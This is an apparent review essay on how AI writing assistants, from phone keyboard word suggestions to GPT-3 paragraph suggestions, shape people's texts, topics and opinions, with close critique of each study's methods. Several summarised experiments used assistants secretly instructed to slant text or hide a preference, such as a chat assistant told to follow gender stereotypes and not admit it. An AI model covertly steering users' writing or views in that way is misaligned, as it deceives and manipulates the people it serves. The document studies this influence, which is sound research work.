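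According to self-perception theory, people often work out what they think by looking at what they have done, much as an observer would, and they feel no discomfort in the process. A person with no settled view on fracking reads their own essay, sees that it opposes fracking, and concludes that they must oppose it too. This should mostly affect people with weak attitudes, and it may explain why so few participants felt influenced.

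The third explanation is biased scanning, in which the task makes one side's arguments easier to recall. The participant has spent several minutes thinking about reasons to ban fracking and almost no time thinking about reasons to allow it. When the participant then answers the survey, the reasons for a ban come to mind first.

Biased scanning could explain an attitude shift among people who accepted no suggestions, because it requires only that they read and consider them. Dissonance or self-perception could also explain the shift, because these people may have written a slanted essay in their own words after seeing slanted suggestions. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know whether attitudes shift in people who saw the suggestions but still wrote a balanced essay.

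How much the form of a suggestion matters depends on why writers' attitudes shift. If biased scanning is the main cause, influence depends on how many one-sided arguments the writer considers. Long suggestions should then influence writers more than short ones, even when rejected, and a second suggestion arguing the other side might cancel the first. If writers are instead bringing their attitudes into line with their essays, influence depends on the final text, so a short suggestion that determines the essay's conclusion could have as much effect as a long one.

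In the 2023 paper, Jakesch and colleagues also considered two simpler explanations. Participants might have learned something from the assistant's arguments, or might have deferred to it as they would to a knowledgeable person. The researchers doubt that learning explains the whole effect, because the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. This is not strong evidence, since the first suggestion could already contain a complete argument, and participants may have accepted slanted text in their opening sentence without believing it. The weaker effect of the list in 2026 is a better reason to think that information explains only part of the effect.

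Some evidence suggests that participants deferred to the assistant. When it contradicted their views, only 15% said that it lacked knowledge or expertise. Such deference would resemble default effects, which occur partly because people take the default as a recommendation. However, participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to follow the assistant, and the experiment presented it as a tool, not a person.

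### Other assistants and longer periods

The 2026 paper repeats the main result of the 2023 paper with newer models, more topics and a better measure of earlier opinions. The two research teams overlap, so it is not an independent replication. Studies by other groups partly support the result, mostly with evidence about text or decisions.

In *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), 123 students in a laboratory wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate whose biography varied only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some with a neutral chat assistant, and some with an assistant that had been told to follow gender stereotypes and not admit it. With the biased assistant, the share of sentences describing independence or achievement was 24 percentage points higher in plans for men than in plans for women. The gap was 12 points among students who wrote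 alone and 3 points with the neutral assistant. Plans that the biased model wrote by itself had a gap of 34 points, so the students reproduced much of its slant, but not all.

This result, from a different model, task and kind of bias, supports the finding that an assistant's framing carries over into people's writing. It does not show whether the students thought differently about men and women afterwards. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased language models did shift participants' opinions.

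Expert knowledge may not offer much protection either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysis specialists an AI coding agent with a hidden, randomly chosen preference between two defensible methods. The specialists chose the method it preferred 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim that the agent persuaded the specialists, who may simply have gone along with it. Because both methods were defensible, the specialists also had less reason to resist than someone with a firm view on the death penalty.

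In all these experiments, the researchers built the bias into the assistant, so the results show that an assistant can influence writers, but not how often ordinary assistants do. GPT-3's tendency to follow the writer's opinion suggests that autocomplete without a hidden instruction may often reinforce what people already think. Such autocomplete can still favour some positions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a study of essays on whether money leads to happiness, in which heavy users of a language model took different positions from people who wrote without one. The groups differed in how much they had relied on the model, so some of the difference in positions may come from the kind of people who were heavy users.

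Both autocomplete papers measured attitudes shortly after a single session. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change was probably temporary, but that their experiment could understate the influence of an assistant people use every day. The best evidence on repetition so far comes from chatbots, and it gives little reason to expect small shifts to add up. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three conditions, one of which was a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group after a single openly persuasive conversation.

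The 2023 autocomplete effect was about six times the size of Kalla's eight-week effect. One likely reason is that autocomplete participants had to write about the issue, with a biased suggestion at almost every pause. People who use a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may rarely raise economic policy. Likewise, most everyday autocomplete appears in messages about subjects such as meetings and deliveries. The laboratory results are more relevant to someone drafting a letter to a newspaper or a comment on a proposed law. Kalla's experiment does not show whether an effect in those cases would last, since its participants were not writing their own opinions with the chatbot's words in front of them.

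Neither autocomplete paper varied the length or number of suggestions. Participants saw one suggestion at a time, which was at least two sentences long in the 2023 paper and about 24 words long in the 2026 paper. Comparing the two experiments can't isolate the effect of length, because their topics, models and survey questions also differed. It is therefore unclear whether a five-word suggestion would have shifted attitudes as much, or at all.

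## What writers do when a suggestion appears

The experiments on opinionated autocomplete measured people's finished texts and the opinions they reported afterwards, but not what happened in the seconds after a suggestion appeared. Bhat and colleagues studied those seconds by interviewing 19 people about their writing sessions and analysing the logs that Jakesch and colleagues had published from their experiment, in which people wrote about social media.

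The 19 interviewees, all from the US or UK, wrote a post on the same question with a GPT-3 assistant that favoured one side. Straight afterwards, each watched a replay of the session on a video call. The interviewer paused it at moments such as when a suggestion appeared and asked what the writer had been thinking. A replay makes it harder to misremember events, but people may still give tidier reasons than they had at the time. All the interviewees had an assistant, so the interviews can't show how often people lose their train of thought when they write alone.

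### Reading, agreeing and rewording

Someone writing alone usually starts from a memory or an idea and then looks for words. In Bhat and colleagues' study, many participants using the assistant started from the suggested words and asked themselves whether they agreed. The researchers call this reactive writing and divide it into three stages.

In the first, attention capture, a suggestion appears where the writer is looking while they are still thinking, and they begin to read it. One participant, a trained writer, would pause to compose a thought and see a suggested sentence appear: "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." They began typing faster to keep suggestions from appearing.

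In the next stage, agreement-governed inclusion, writers insert a suggestion if they broadly agree with it. Their standard is often low. One writer accepted sentences because they did not contradict the planned argument. Another had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". It is much easier to agree that harassment is a real problem than to decide that it is one of the main things to say about social media.

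Fluent prose made participants accept suggestions even more readily. One participant thought the assistant's vocabulary showed knowledge of the subject, read its suggestions in full until about the fourth sentence, then started inserting them without reading to the end.

Finally, in post-hoc personalization, writers adapt the suggested text to their own voice and experience but usually keep its framing. One participant, unsure whether the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, softened "overall, social media is good for society" by deleting "overall", but kept the positive verdict. The same participant accepted a sentence about social media connecting people around the world, then added a personal experience to explain why it was true. If they had started with the experience, they might have made a different claim.

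Some participants talked about grey text as if it were already in their post. One called suggestions "more like a default", and another described leaving a suggestion in if they agreed with it. If many people see grey text this way, it may have some of the influence of a default, even though it isn't one.

Participants still felt in control, because they could reject or change anything. One cited having turned down some of the AI's suggestions as evidence that it had not influenced the post. But writers who turn down some suggestions still don't choose which ideas the AI offers them. Three of the 19 never came to like the assistant and mostly found it intrusive. Nineteen interviews can show that people do these things, but not how common each one is.

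### Where the saved time went

People who wrote with an AI assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one, which suggests that the assistant did more than save typing. They spent an average of 248 or 250 seconds on their post, depending on which side the assistant favoured, compared with 269 seconds for people without one. These figures come from the logs of 1,291 sessions, which were left from the original 1,506 after Bhat and colleagues removed incomplete sessions and those with unusual writing or pause times.

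Suggestions were on the screen for 109 to 112 seconds of an average session. The researchers used the control group's logs to work out when suggestions would have appeared, and found that people would have spent 72 seconds of that time pausing anyway.

| Average per session | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 269 s | 248–250 s |
| Time with a suggestion on screen | 72 s (simulated) | 109–112 s |
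| Remaining time | 197 s | 136–141 s |
| Share of text from the AI | None | About 31% |

The remaining time (third row, calculated by subtraction), which includes most of the typing, fell by nearly a minute, or about 30%. This is close to the share of text that people no longer had to type. Longer pauses offset about two thirds of that reduction, which helps explain why the overall saving was small.

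Bhat and colleagues treat the extra pause time as a minimum estimate of how long people spent evaluating suggestions. But people may have spent some of that time waiting for the text to appear letter by letter or inserting it one word at a time, which also takes a few seconds.

The overall time saving is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 36 seconds for the favourable assistant. The reported 1,512 degrees of freedom are also too many for a regression on 1,291 sessions, so the researchers may have used a different set of sessions from the one they describe. Comparing medians gives a similar result, though. The typical participant with an assistant took 25% of their words from it and finished about 10% sooner.

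These figures also combine very different people. According to Jakesch and colleagues, about one participant in four accepted no suggestions, and one in ten took more than three quarters of their post from the assistant. For those who accepted none, reading suggestions could only add to the time they took.

### The effect of a short pause

The assistant offered suggestions when a writer stopped typing for one and a half to two seconds. This is longer than the gaps between keystrokes, but short enough that a suggestion can appear while someone is still thinking. One participant was still framing a sentence when the suggestion appeared. Another said the AI took one second to produce what would have taken them time to think of.

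Judging by the simulated figure of 72 seconds, this can happen often. People writing alone spent over a quarter of their session in pauses long enough to trigger a suggestion, and they presumably used many of those pauses to decide what to say next. An assistant that triggers after two seconds shows writers a suggested next sentence during nearly all of them.

Waiting for a pause seems to raise acceptance, at least among programmers. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) reports an acceptance rate of 4.9% when suggestions appeared without delay, 15.4% with fixed delays and 18.6% with an adaptive delay. While a programmer was writing new code, the adaptive delay ranged from 0.8 to 1.4 seconds. The more suggestions they had accepted in the last minute, the shorter it was. The share of suggestions that programmers dismissed without reading fell from 8.3% to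 0.36%.

Only nine programmers used the tool enough to count, and they tried the versions one after another, so growing familiarity could account for part of the increase in acceptance. Pauses may also mean something different in opinion writing, because a programmer who pauses after naming a function has usually decided what it should do, while someone who pauses after typing "Social media is" may not have decided anything. If so, delaying a suggestion may increase acceptance partly because the suggestion appears before the writer has formed an opinion.

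Bhat and colleagues used only one delay, so they cannot say whether waiting five or ten seconds would have given writers more time to form their own ideas. A longer wait would avoid interrupting people who were only looking for a word. Suggestions would then mostly reach people who were stuck, who might welcome the help but also be more easily influenced.

Newer assistants still rely on pauses. The one in *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) offers help when the writer has been inactive for a while or asks for it. Its designers kept this familiar trigger so that they could study what kind of help to offer without also changing the timing. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), 16 people spent a week with AI helpers whose roles and timing they set themselves. They judged the timing to be good when the help matched what they were trying to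 do at that moment, which an assistant cannot tell from the length of a pause.

### How much more people wrote about suggested topics

Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and the posts into topics to see whether suggestions changed what people wrote about. In the sessions with the critical assistant, for example, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the final text.

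For each suggestion that participants saw on a topic, they wrote about 4.43 more words on it, of which they typed about 1.95 themselves. At that rate, someone who saw three suggestions about loneliness would write about 13 more words on it than if they had seen none. They would type about 6 of those words and accept the other 7 or so from the assistant. Thirteen words is about one sentence, or 12% of a typical 112-word post.

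The calculation assumes that every suggestion adds the same amount. But a third suggestion about loneliness probably adds less than the first, because the writer has already dealt with the subject or is tired of it.

Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the post would mention it at all by 3.97, and the odds that participants would type something about it themselves by 1.65. If 20% of people would otherwise have written about loneliness (odds of 1 to 4), the larger ratio would raise that share to about 50%. From the same starting point, the smaller ratio would raise it to 29%.

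### Did the suggestion or the writer come first?

These figures may overstate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions depend partly on what the writer has already written. A man who has just typed that his nephew never looks up from his phone might get a suggestion about addiction, then write two more sentences about the nephew that he would have written anyway. People with a lot to say about a topic also pause more often while writing about it, and each pause triggers another suggestion.

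Writers influenced the opinions in the assistant's suggestions. When the assistant suggested whole sentences, 86% of them supported the intended side, but the share fell to 62% when it completed sentences that the writer had started. A half-written sentence should constrain a suggestion's topic at least as much as its opinion.

Bhat and colleagues also totalled each person's words on a topic over the whole session, which adds to the problem because the 1.95 self-written words can include some that the person typed before the suggestion appeared. The logs record the order of events, so it should be possible to count only what people typed after the first suggestion on a topic they had not yet mentioned. That would remove much but not all of the ambiguity, because some people would have reached the topic later without help.

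Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence, because differences in what participants already cared about should roughly balance out. Compared with the control group, participants whose assistant praised social media devoted more of their posts to global connections, friends and family, while those whose assistant criticised it devoted more to addiction, bullying and loneliness. The assistants therefore changed what people wrote about, even if the exact number of words per suggestion is unreliable.

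Data cleaning may have weakened this comparison. The researchers dropped about 9% of the control group's sessions but about 17% in each group with an assistant. One reason for dropping a session was unusual pausing, which the assistant could have caused, so the people who remained may differ slightly between groups. This seems unlikely to explain the whole change in topics, but it could matter more for the 20-second difference in time.

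The two assistants differed in opinion as well as topic. Someone whom an assistant had persuaded to criticise social media would naturally write about its harms, even without further prompting. In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by randomly assigning the topic that each person's GPT-2 assistant favoured: hobbies and interests, work and education, or hospitality. They asked people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a hospitality website and analysed 192 of the introductions.

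| Average words written about | Interests assistant | Work assistant | Hospitality assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Hospitality and guests | 37.5 | 28.8 | 40.7 |

People whose assistant favoured a topic wrote more words about it than the other participants did. The difference was least clear for hospitality, perhaps because everyone introducing themselves to guests writes about guests. The two researchers who sorted the sentences into topics knew which assistant each person had used. This could have affected how they sorted ambiguous sentences, but a difference between 7 and 20 words is hard to explain that way alone. This is the better evidence that suggestions can change a writer's choice of topic without first changing their opinion. Mor Naaman and Maurice Jakesch also worked on the two social media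 studies, so this study is not independent support.

### Ideas from rejected suggestions

A writer can reject a suggestion and still take up its topic. Bhat and colleagues interviewed one participant who turned a suggestion down and then wanted to put their own spin on it. Two others disagreed so strongly with the suggestions they saw that they wrote against them.

A writer who argues against a suggestion may still take her topic from it, so it helps to distinguish influence on topic from influence on opinion. Suppose a woman plans to write about her family's group chat and sees a suggestion that social media helps small businesses. She rejects it and writes that small businesses now have to pay for advertisements just to reach their own customers. The acceptance log would show no influence, and a rater would find that her opinion opposes the assistant's. But her post is now about small businesses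 and may never mention the family chat. Arguing against the suggestion might even strengthen her original view, if people persuade themselves with the arguments they write.

The figure of 1.95 self-written words combines this kind of uptake with words from people who accepted a sentence and then added an example, as the participant with the story about global connections did. Poddar and colleagues came closer to separating the two. After adjusting for how many suggested words people had accepted, they still found about 10 more words on hobbies and interests from users of the interests assistant than from users of the work assistant, compared with about 12 before the adjustment. If the adjustment is right, most of the effect on that topic did not depend on accepting text. The adjustment is only a rough guide because participants chose how much to accept, as they did in the 2026 experiments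 that Dolan describes.

Writers might notice this influence more if the editor pointed it out. Welzel and Vincent built an editor that shows people, as they write, how closely their text resembles the AI's. Four people tried it while thinking aloud, and it seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing. A display like this should work best for reworded suggestions. It could mislead someone who is rebutting a suggestion, because the rebuttal may share many of the suggestion's words.

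### Advice for designers

Bhat and colleagues recommend using inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is clear, so that the text helps people say what they already mean. Ideas that could change the topic, stance or framing should appear less often and further from the cursor, such as in a side panel. They also suggest showing alternatives and indicating how each would change the surrounding text, because a single polished sentence can look like the obvious way to continue.

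The researchers did not test any of this. Everyone who had an assistant saw one inline suggestion at a time after a short pause, so the study doesn't show whether another design would influence people less. Other researchers have tested side panels. The researchers in this study also note that their assistant was deliberately opinionated and interrupted often, which probably makes reactive writing look more common than it is with ordinary autocomplete.

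The advice about inline text follows most directly from the interviews, but it requires a program to recognise when a writer's direction is clear. One crude method would be to finish sentences but never start them. The drop from 86% to 62% suggests that this would make a slanted assistant less slanted, though still far from neutral. The method would also fail for openings such as "The main problem with social media is", where the writer has decided to make a criticism but may not have decided which one.

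Showing several suggestions at once would help only if they differed in substance. An assistant with a hidden instruction to criticise social media could offer suggestions about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The writer could choose the topic, but every option would be critical of social media, and the writer would spend longer reading before returning to their own thoughts.

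## Single words or phrases on a phone keyboard

Jakesch, Williams-Ceci and their colleagues tested assistants that offered a full sentence or more. Phone keyboards usually offer three single words in a bar above the keys, and it is not obvious that suggestions this short could change what a person writes. Between 2016 and 2020, Kenneth Arnold, Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues ran three experiments on how keyboard suggestions affect writing. Only the earliest experiment compared single words directly with phrases.

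### The same words with a preview

In 2016, Arnold and colleagues asked 20 students to write four restaurant reviews each on a phone, two with each of two keyboards. Both keyboards suggested the same three words, but one also previewed the five words that would follow each suggestion. Each tap inserted one word. Students named their restaurants before they started, so the suggestions could not affect which meals they wrote about.

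With the preview, students took 45% of their words from suggestions, compared with 28% without it. This was partly because they were more willing to tap. When a word they wrote was on a button, they typed it by hand 28% of the time with the preview and 44% without it. The words they wrote were also on a button more often when they needed them, 63% of the time with the preview and 51% without it. Greater willingness to tap would alone have raised the share of inserted words from 28% to about 37%. The other eight points or so came from students writing more of the words that the keyboard offered.

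Students also inserted phrases as units. They accepted an average of 2.8 words in a row with the preview and 1.5 without it, and 14% of the runs with the preview went to the end of the six visible words. With the preview, about a quarter of the taps that followed another suggestion came within 0.3 seconds, which leaves little time to reconsider each word and hardly ever happened without the preview. A student who can see all of "the staff are super friendly" may decide once to insert it because it is roughly right, rather than choosing each word separately and having a chance to stop before "super".

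Arnold and colleagues conclude that people treat phrases as suggestions about what to say, and single words as predictions of what they are about to type. The students' ratings support a milder version of this. On a five-point scale, they rated the phrase keyboard 2.8 and the word keyboard 2.1 for helping them think of how to say things. For helping them think of what to say, the ratings were 3.0 and 2.3, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Even the phrase keyboard's ratings were no better than neutral. Some students liked the ideas they got from phrases, but others found the phrases trite and said that single words let them write in their own words. Eleven of the 20 students preferred the word keyboard.

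The analysis left out 19 of the 80 reviews because more than 95% of their text came from suggestions. Four students wrote all four of their reviews this way, on both keyboards, so leaving out these reviews probably did not favour either keyboard. The novelty of the feature is a bigger concern. In *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content*, a doctoral thesis that brings the three experiments together, Arnold (2020) says the effects are probably overestimates because students may have overused an unfamiliar feature to see how it worked or to please the experimenter.

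### The cost of reading a suggestion

The students inserted far more words with the phrase keyboard but wrote no faster (20.0 words per minute, against 20.9 with single words). They moved through a phrase quickly once they had started it, but they paused longer before it (1.2 seconds, against 0.9) and, according to the thesis, after it (1.8 seconds, against 1.3).

Even short suggestions take time to read. In *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (Quinn and Zhai, 2016), people copied text on a phone keyboard that showed suggestions always, never, or only when they were likely enough to be right. When suggestions appeared more often, people pressed fewer keys and preferred the keyboard, but they took longer on average to enter the text.

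Kristensson (2021), in *Do you use predictive text?*, gives figures that make the trade-off easy to work out. Pressing a key takes about 0.26 seconds, while looking at a suggestion and selecting it takes about 0.45 seconds. As a rough approximation:

time saved = 0.26 × (key presses avoided) − 0.45 × (looks at the suggestions)

This slightly overstates the time taken by a look that finds nothing, since no tap follows it. A suggestion that avoids five key presses saves 0.85 seconds if the writer finds it at the first look. If it takes three looks, ignoring the bar would have been slightly faster. For a two-letter word, even a successful first look saves almost no time.

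Kristensson and a colleague simulated many strategies for using predictive text. The best was to look at suggestions only for words of at least six letters, and only after typing the first three. That gained two words per minute, while the worst strategies lost up to eight. Real users do not seem to type faster with predictive text. Among more than 37,000 volunteers who copied sentences on their own phones, those who used it averaged 33 words per minute, compared with 35 for those with no such help. *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* (2023), which took account of natural typing speed among 15,162 people, found that slower typists used suggestions more often, which may explain part of this gap, but also that doing so slowed them down further.

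Li and Feit (2026), in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry*, trained a simulated typist to decide when to look at the suggestion bar. They cite research showing that selecting a suggestion can be up to three times as demanding as an ordinary key press, and that people check the bar much more often than they select from it. In their simulations, the best trade-off came when suggestions were right about 60–70% of the time. When suggestions were more accurate, the typist used them more, but also over-relied on them and failed more often.

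The simulated typist always has a target word, as does a person copying a sentence, so a suggestion can save or waste their time but can't give them an idea. People composing a review can also get ideas from suggestions. The students in the 2016 experiment wrote 20 words per minute, or five characters every three seconds. At Kristensson's speed, the key presses would take only 1.3 of those seconds. The students spent some of the remaining time correcting mistakes (roughly one tap in five was a backspace), but presumably also spent a good deal of it thinking. If a phrase saves a writer two seconds of wondering what else to say about a restaurant, it is worth a second's reading, even if the writer then types the thought by hand. This would explain how phrases could be useful without making anyone type faster. It also means that writers may save time by adopting a suggested idea instead of working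 out their own.

### Ideas, wording and a half-finished sentence

Suggestions contribute different things depending on how far the writer has got. Bhat, Agashe and colleagues studied this in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) with 14 amateur writers in India, most of them non-native speakers of English. Each watched two films and reviewed them while thinking aloud. During the second review, suggested phrases appeared inside the text. The participants used an online editor rather than a phone keyboard, and the phrases came from GPT-2, a 2019 model that the researchers had trained further on either favourable or unfavourable film reviews.

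Bhat and colleagues analysed the sessions with a 2012 model of writing by John Hayes. In this model, a writer proposes ideas, translates them into language, transcribes the language as text, and evaluates the results throughout. They added a description of what the writer has in mind when a suggestion appears, which may be part of an idea, a complete idea, or an idea already partly in words. A suggested phrase can help with the wording if the writer has already decided to criticise the ending, or supply the idea if they are still choosing what to discuss.

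Writers used parts of suggestions in their reviews even when they disagreed with the whole suggestion. Suggestions also distracted some writers and changed their plans. Everyone wrote their second review with suggestions, so practice or the film could explain some of the differences from the first. The sample is also too small to show how often writers borrow in this way.

### Phrases that lean positive

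A keyboard's suggestions can favour one opinion without anyone intending it. *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018) describes a system trained on equal numbers of restaurant reviews at each rating from one to five stars. Raters compared the phrases it suggested with what reviewers had written at the same points. They judged the suggestion more positive in 164 of 263 cases at the start of a sentence, and in 112 of the 184 mid-sentence cases where they saw a difference.

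The researchers are not sure why, since the training data was balanced, but they note that even one-star reviews contain positive phrases. When they repeated the comparison with single words, they found no clear lean. This is direct evidence that longer suggestions can be more slanted, although it concerns the suggestions and not their effect on writers.

To measure that effect, the researchers had 38 people each write four reviews of good and bad restaurant experiences with a phrase keyboard. They skewed the suggested phrases towards positive sentiment for two of the reviews and towards negative sentiment for the other two. The system started with the most likely phrases and swapped in more positive or more negative ones if each replacement was at least 36% as likely as the original. Without this limit, the most extreme phrases were sometimes ungrammatical or irrelevant, and people in pilot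 studies tended to ignore phrases that seemed irrelevant. The researchers called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants would not read them as instructions.

Reviews written with the positive phrases scored higher for positive content than those written with the "negative" phrases, at 1.22 compared with 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 2. The gap is a little under 0.4 standard deviations, or about three quarters of the difference associated with one extra star. There was no detectable difference in negative content. The "negative" phrases were slightly positive on average, so the experiment compared very favourable suggestions with less favourable ones and did not test the effect of truly negative ones.

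Participants also rated each restaurant before and after writing about it. Their ratings rose by 0.27 stars with the positive phrases and by 0.10 with the negative ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The phrases changed the reviews but did not detectably change the reviewers' opinions. With only 38 people, the experiment could have missed an attitude shift as small as those Jakesch and colleagues later found. Participants commented more favourably on the positive phrases, so their satisfaction would have been a poor guide to whether the keyboard was distorting their reviews.

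### What a single word can change

Neither of these experiments included people who wrote without suggestions, so they left open whether single-word suggestions have any influence. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked 109 people to caption 12 photographs on their own phones. Each person wrote four captions with three single-word suggestions always visible, four with suggestions visible only when the system was confident, and four with none. The suggestions came from an LSTM, a type of neural network now largely replaced by newer designs, which was trained on image captions.

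The researchers counted a word as predictable if the system would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written with suggestions switched off, so the test measures what people wrote regardless of how they entered it.

| Average per caption (rounded) | No suggestions | Only when confident | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable words | 7.9 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
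| Unpredictable words | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Total words | 14.6 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

With suggestions always visible, people used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6). Their captions were also shorter, which is surprising because people who only wanted to save effort should have written their shortest captions when they had to type letter by letter.

The researchers suggest that the keyboard sometimes led people to skip a word. For example, someone about to write "a green tennis court" might see "tennis" on a button, tap it, and leave out "green". People may also have replaced a specific word with a more predictable one, such as writing "man" instead of "hitter". In a follow-up analysis, captions written with suggestions always visible did contain slightly fewer colour words. Both explanations need a separate test because the researchers thought of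 them after seeing the results.

Showing suggestions less often did not reduce their effect proportionally. The researchers set the confidence threshold to hide the keyboard's suggestions about half the time, but the number of unpredictable words still fell by about three quarters as much as when suggestions were always visible. The estimates are too uncertain to put much weight on the exact ratio. Still, a designer who shows only confident suggestions, as Gmail's Smart Compose does, can't assume this removes most of their influence on wording.

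A single word can matter more than a missing colour when it settles a fact about a story, such as whether a new president is "he" or "she". *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026) analysed short stories by 414 people, who each continued seven openings on a phone. The openings introduced characters such as a doctor, a new president and someone about to marry. Of these writers, 340 saw up to three suggested next words, and 74 wrote without suggestions. The suggestions came from Llama 2, a 2023 language model, which the researchers instructed to follow gender stereotypes in some stories and break them in others.

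In some scenarios, suggestions that broke stereotypes significantly increased the share of stories that broke them, for example by making the president a woman. But participants overrode these suggestions much more often than suggestions that fitted the stereotype. Stories that broke the stereotype never outnumbered those that followed it in any scenario, even when every relevant suggestion went against the stereotype. Baumler and Daumé therefore regard their result as an upper limit on what changing the suggestions alone could achieve, since a real keyboard would probably offer a mixture of both kinds.

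The effects on personality traits, such as whether a doctor was confident or a president benevolent, were less clear. This may be partly because there was less to measure: stories clearly gave a character the relevant trait only 54% of the time on average, compared with 70% for gender. One-word suggestions may also influence personality less than gender. A pronoun is enough to show that a character is a woman, but showing that she is unsure of herself usually takes a phrase or a scene, most of which the writer has to supply. Writers may also have had firmer expectations about some characters than others, which the experiment did not control for.

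### How much depends on length

Only the 2016 experiment changed the length of suggestions and measured the effect on people's writing. It is good evidence that seeing a few more words makes writers accept more text and choose more of the suggested words. It did not measure whether phrases influence a review's verdict or the reviewer's opinion more than single words do. Comparing the later experiments does not answer this either, because one measured positive sentiment in reviews written with phrase suggestions and another measured predictable wording in captions written with single-word suggestions.

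If the researchers had also tested the 2018 keyboard with the previews hidden, they could have compared skewed phrases with skewed single words, and both with a group that had no suggestions. Phrases would probably have affected the reviews more, since they carry more sentiment. But a single word could have nearly as much effect where it determines the opinion expressed, as "best" or "worst" might after "The".

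Newer models could change the result in either direction. Baumler and Daumé note that large companies have begun to use transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, for predictive text on phones. The phrases that students found trite in 2016 came from a system that looked back only a few words. A current model would probably suggest phrases that more people accept, but some would be closer to what the writer was going to say anyway, so each accepted phrase could change the content less on average.

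The phrasing of a suggestion may matter as well as its length. In a small final study in Arnold's thesis, writers often considered even high-quality example sentences irrelevant to what they were writing, but found the same content useful when it was phrased as a question. "The service was slow but friendly" gives a reviewer both a topic and a verdict, while "How was the service?" suggests the topic and leaves the verdict to the reviewer.

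## Sentences, paragraphs or whole messages

A phone screen has room for only a few suggested words, so the keyboard experiments could not test anything longer than a phrase. With GPT-3, researchers could compare sentences with paragraphs and complete emails, and experiments published in 2023 and 2024 did so using the same version of the model. They give good evidence that the length of suggestions changes how people write and how much they feel the result is theirs, but much weaker evidence that it changes how much the AI influences their opinions.

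### Three essays from each writer

In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024), 131 people each wrote three short essays on questions such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. They wrote one without AI, one with suggestions of up to 30 tokens and one with suggestions of up to 150. A token is a word or part of a word, so these limits are roughly 20 and 110 English words, or about a sentence and a paragraph. Each essay had to reach 250 words, so accepting two paragraph-length suggestions could supply most of it.

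The participants came from the health system of a large American university and included office staff and patients as well as healthcare workers. They shared their screens on video calls while they wrote, so the researchers could check that nobody was using ChatGPT. Better essays earned a bonus, which gave people a reason to reject poor text.

In both AI conditions, pressing Tab brought up five suggestions below the text and previewed the first one in the essay. The suggestions differed in length between conditions but not in number, placement or how users brought them up, which makes this a cleaner test of length than most.

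| Change compared with no AI | Sentences | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Perceived ownership (1–20) | −3.66 | −5.65 |
| Satisfaction (1–20) | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| Edits per essay | −334 | −795 |
| Self-reported influence (1–20) | +5.07 | +5.91 |

Two raters judged essays written with sentence suggestions slightly worse than those written without AI, and essays written with paragraph suggestions slightly better. Dhillon and colleagues think that sentence suggestions interrupt a writer's train of thought, while a paragraph offers a structure to build on, but the experiment did not test this explanation. People who do not write regularly gained most from paragraph suggestions (0.53 points). Only about seven participants were professional writers, too few to draw conclusions about that group.

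The improvement of 0.18 with paragraphs is less certain than it looks. Its standard error (a measure of how much an estimate could vary by chance) is 0.06, compared with 0.13 for sentences, although both come from the same number of essays. If the standard error were 0.13 for both, chance could easily explain the improvement. The gap of 0.47 between sentences and paragraphs is harder to attribute to chance.

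Writers made about 2,350 edits per essay without AI and about a third fewer when the AI suggested paragraphs. The count includes everything people added, so it mostly measures typing. The drop therefore does not show that writers checked the AI's paragraphs less carefully than its sentences.

The result for ownership is firmer. Without AI, people rated their ownership at about 19 out of 20. Their rating fell to nearly 16 with sentence suggestions and nearly 14 with paragraph suggestions. The two-point difference between the AI conditions is about 2.7 times its standard error, even if the two estimates are treated as independent.

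Another problem is that the researchers used only three of the six possible essay orders. They report that people wrote better essays straight after the sentence condition, and suggest that people had learned to use the tool. But all of those essays were written with paragraph suggestions, which could explain the improvement. The researchers also suggest that people came to rely on paragraph suggestions and wrote worse once they lost them. Every essay that directly followed the paragraph condition was written without AI, so the study cannot separate the effect of reliance from the ordinary difference between those two conditions.

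### Did paragraphs influence opinions more?

Dhillon and colleagues describe influence as "somewhat higher" with paragraphs than with sentences, but their figures do not establish that longer suggestions have more influence on opinions.

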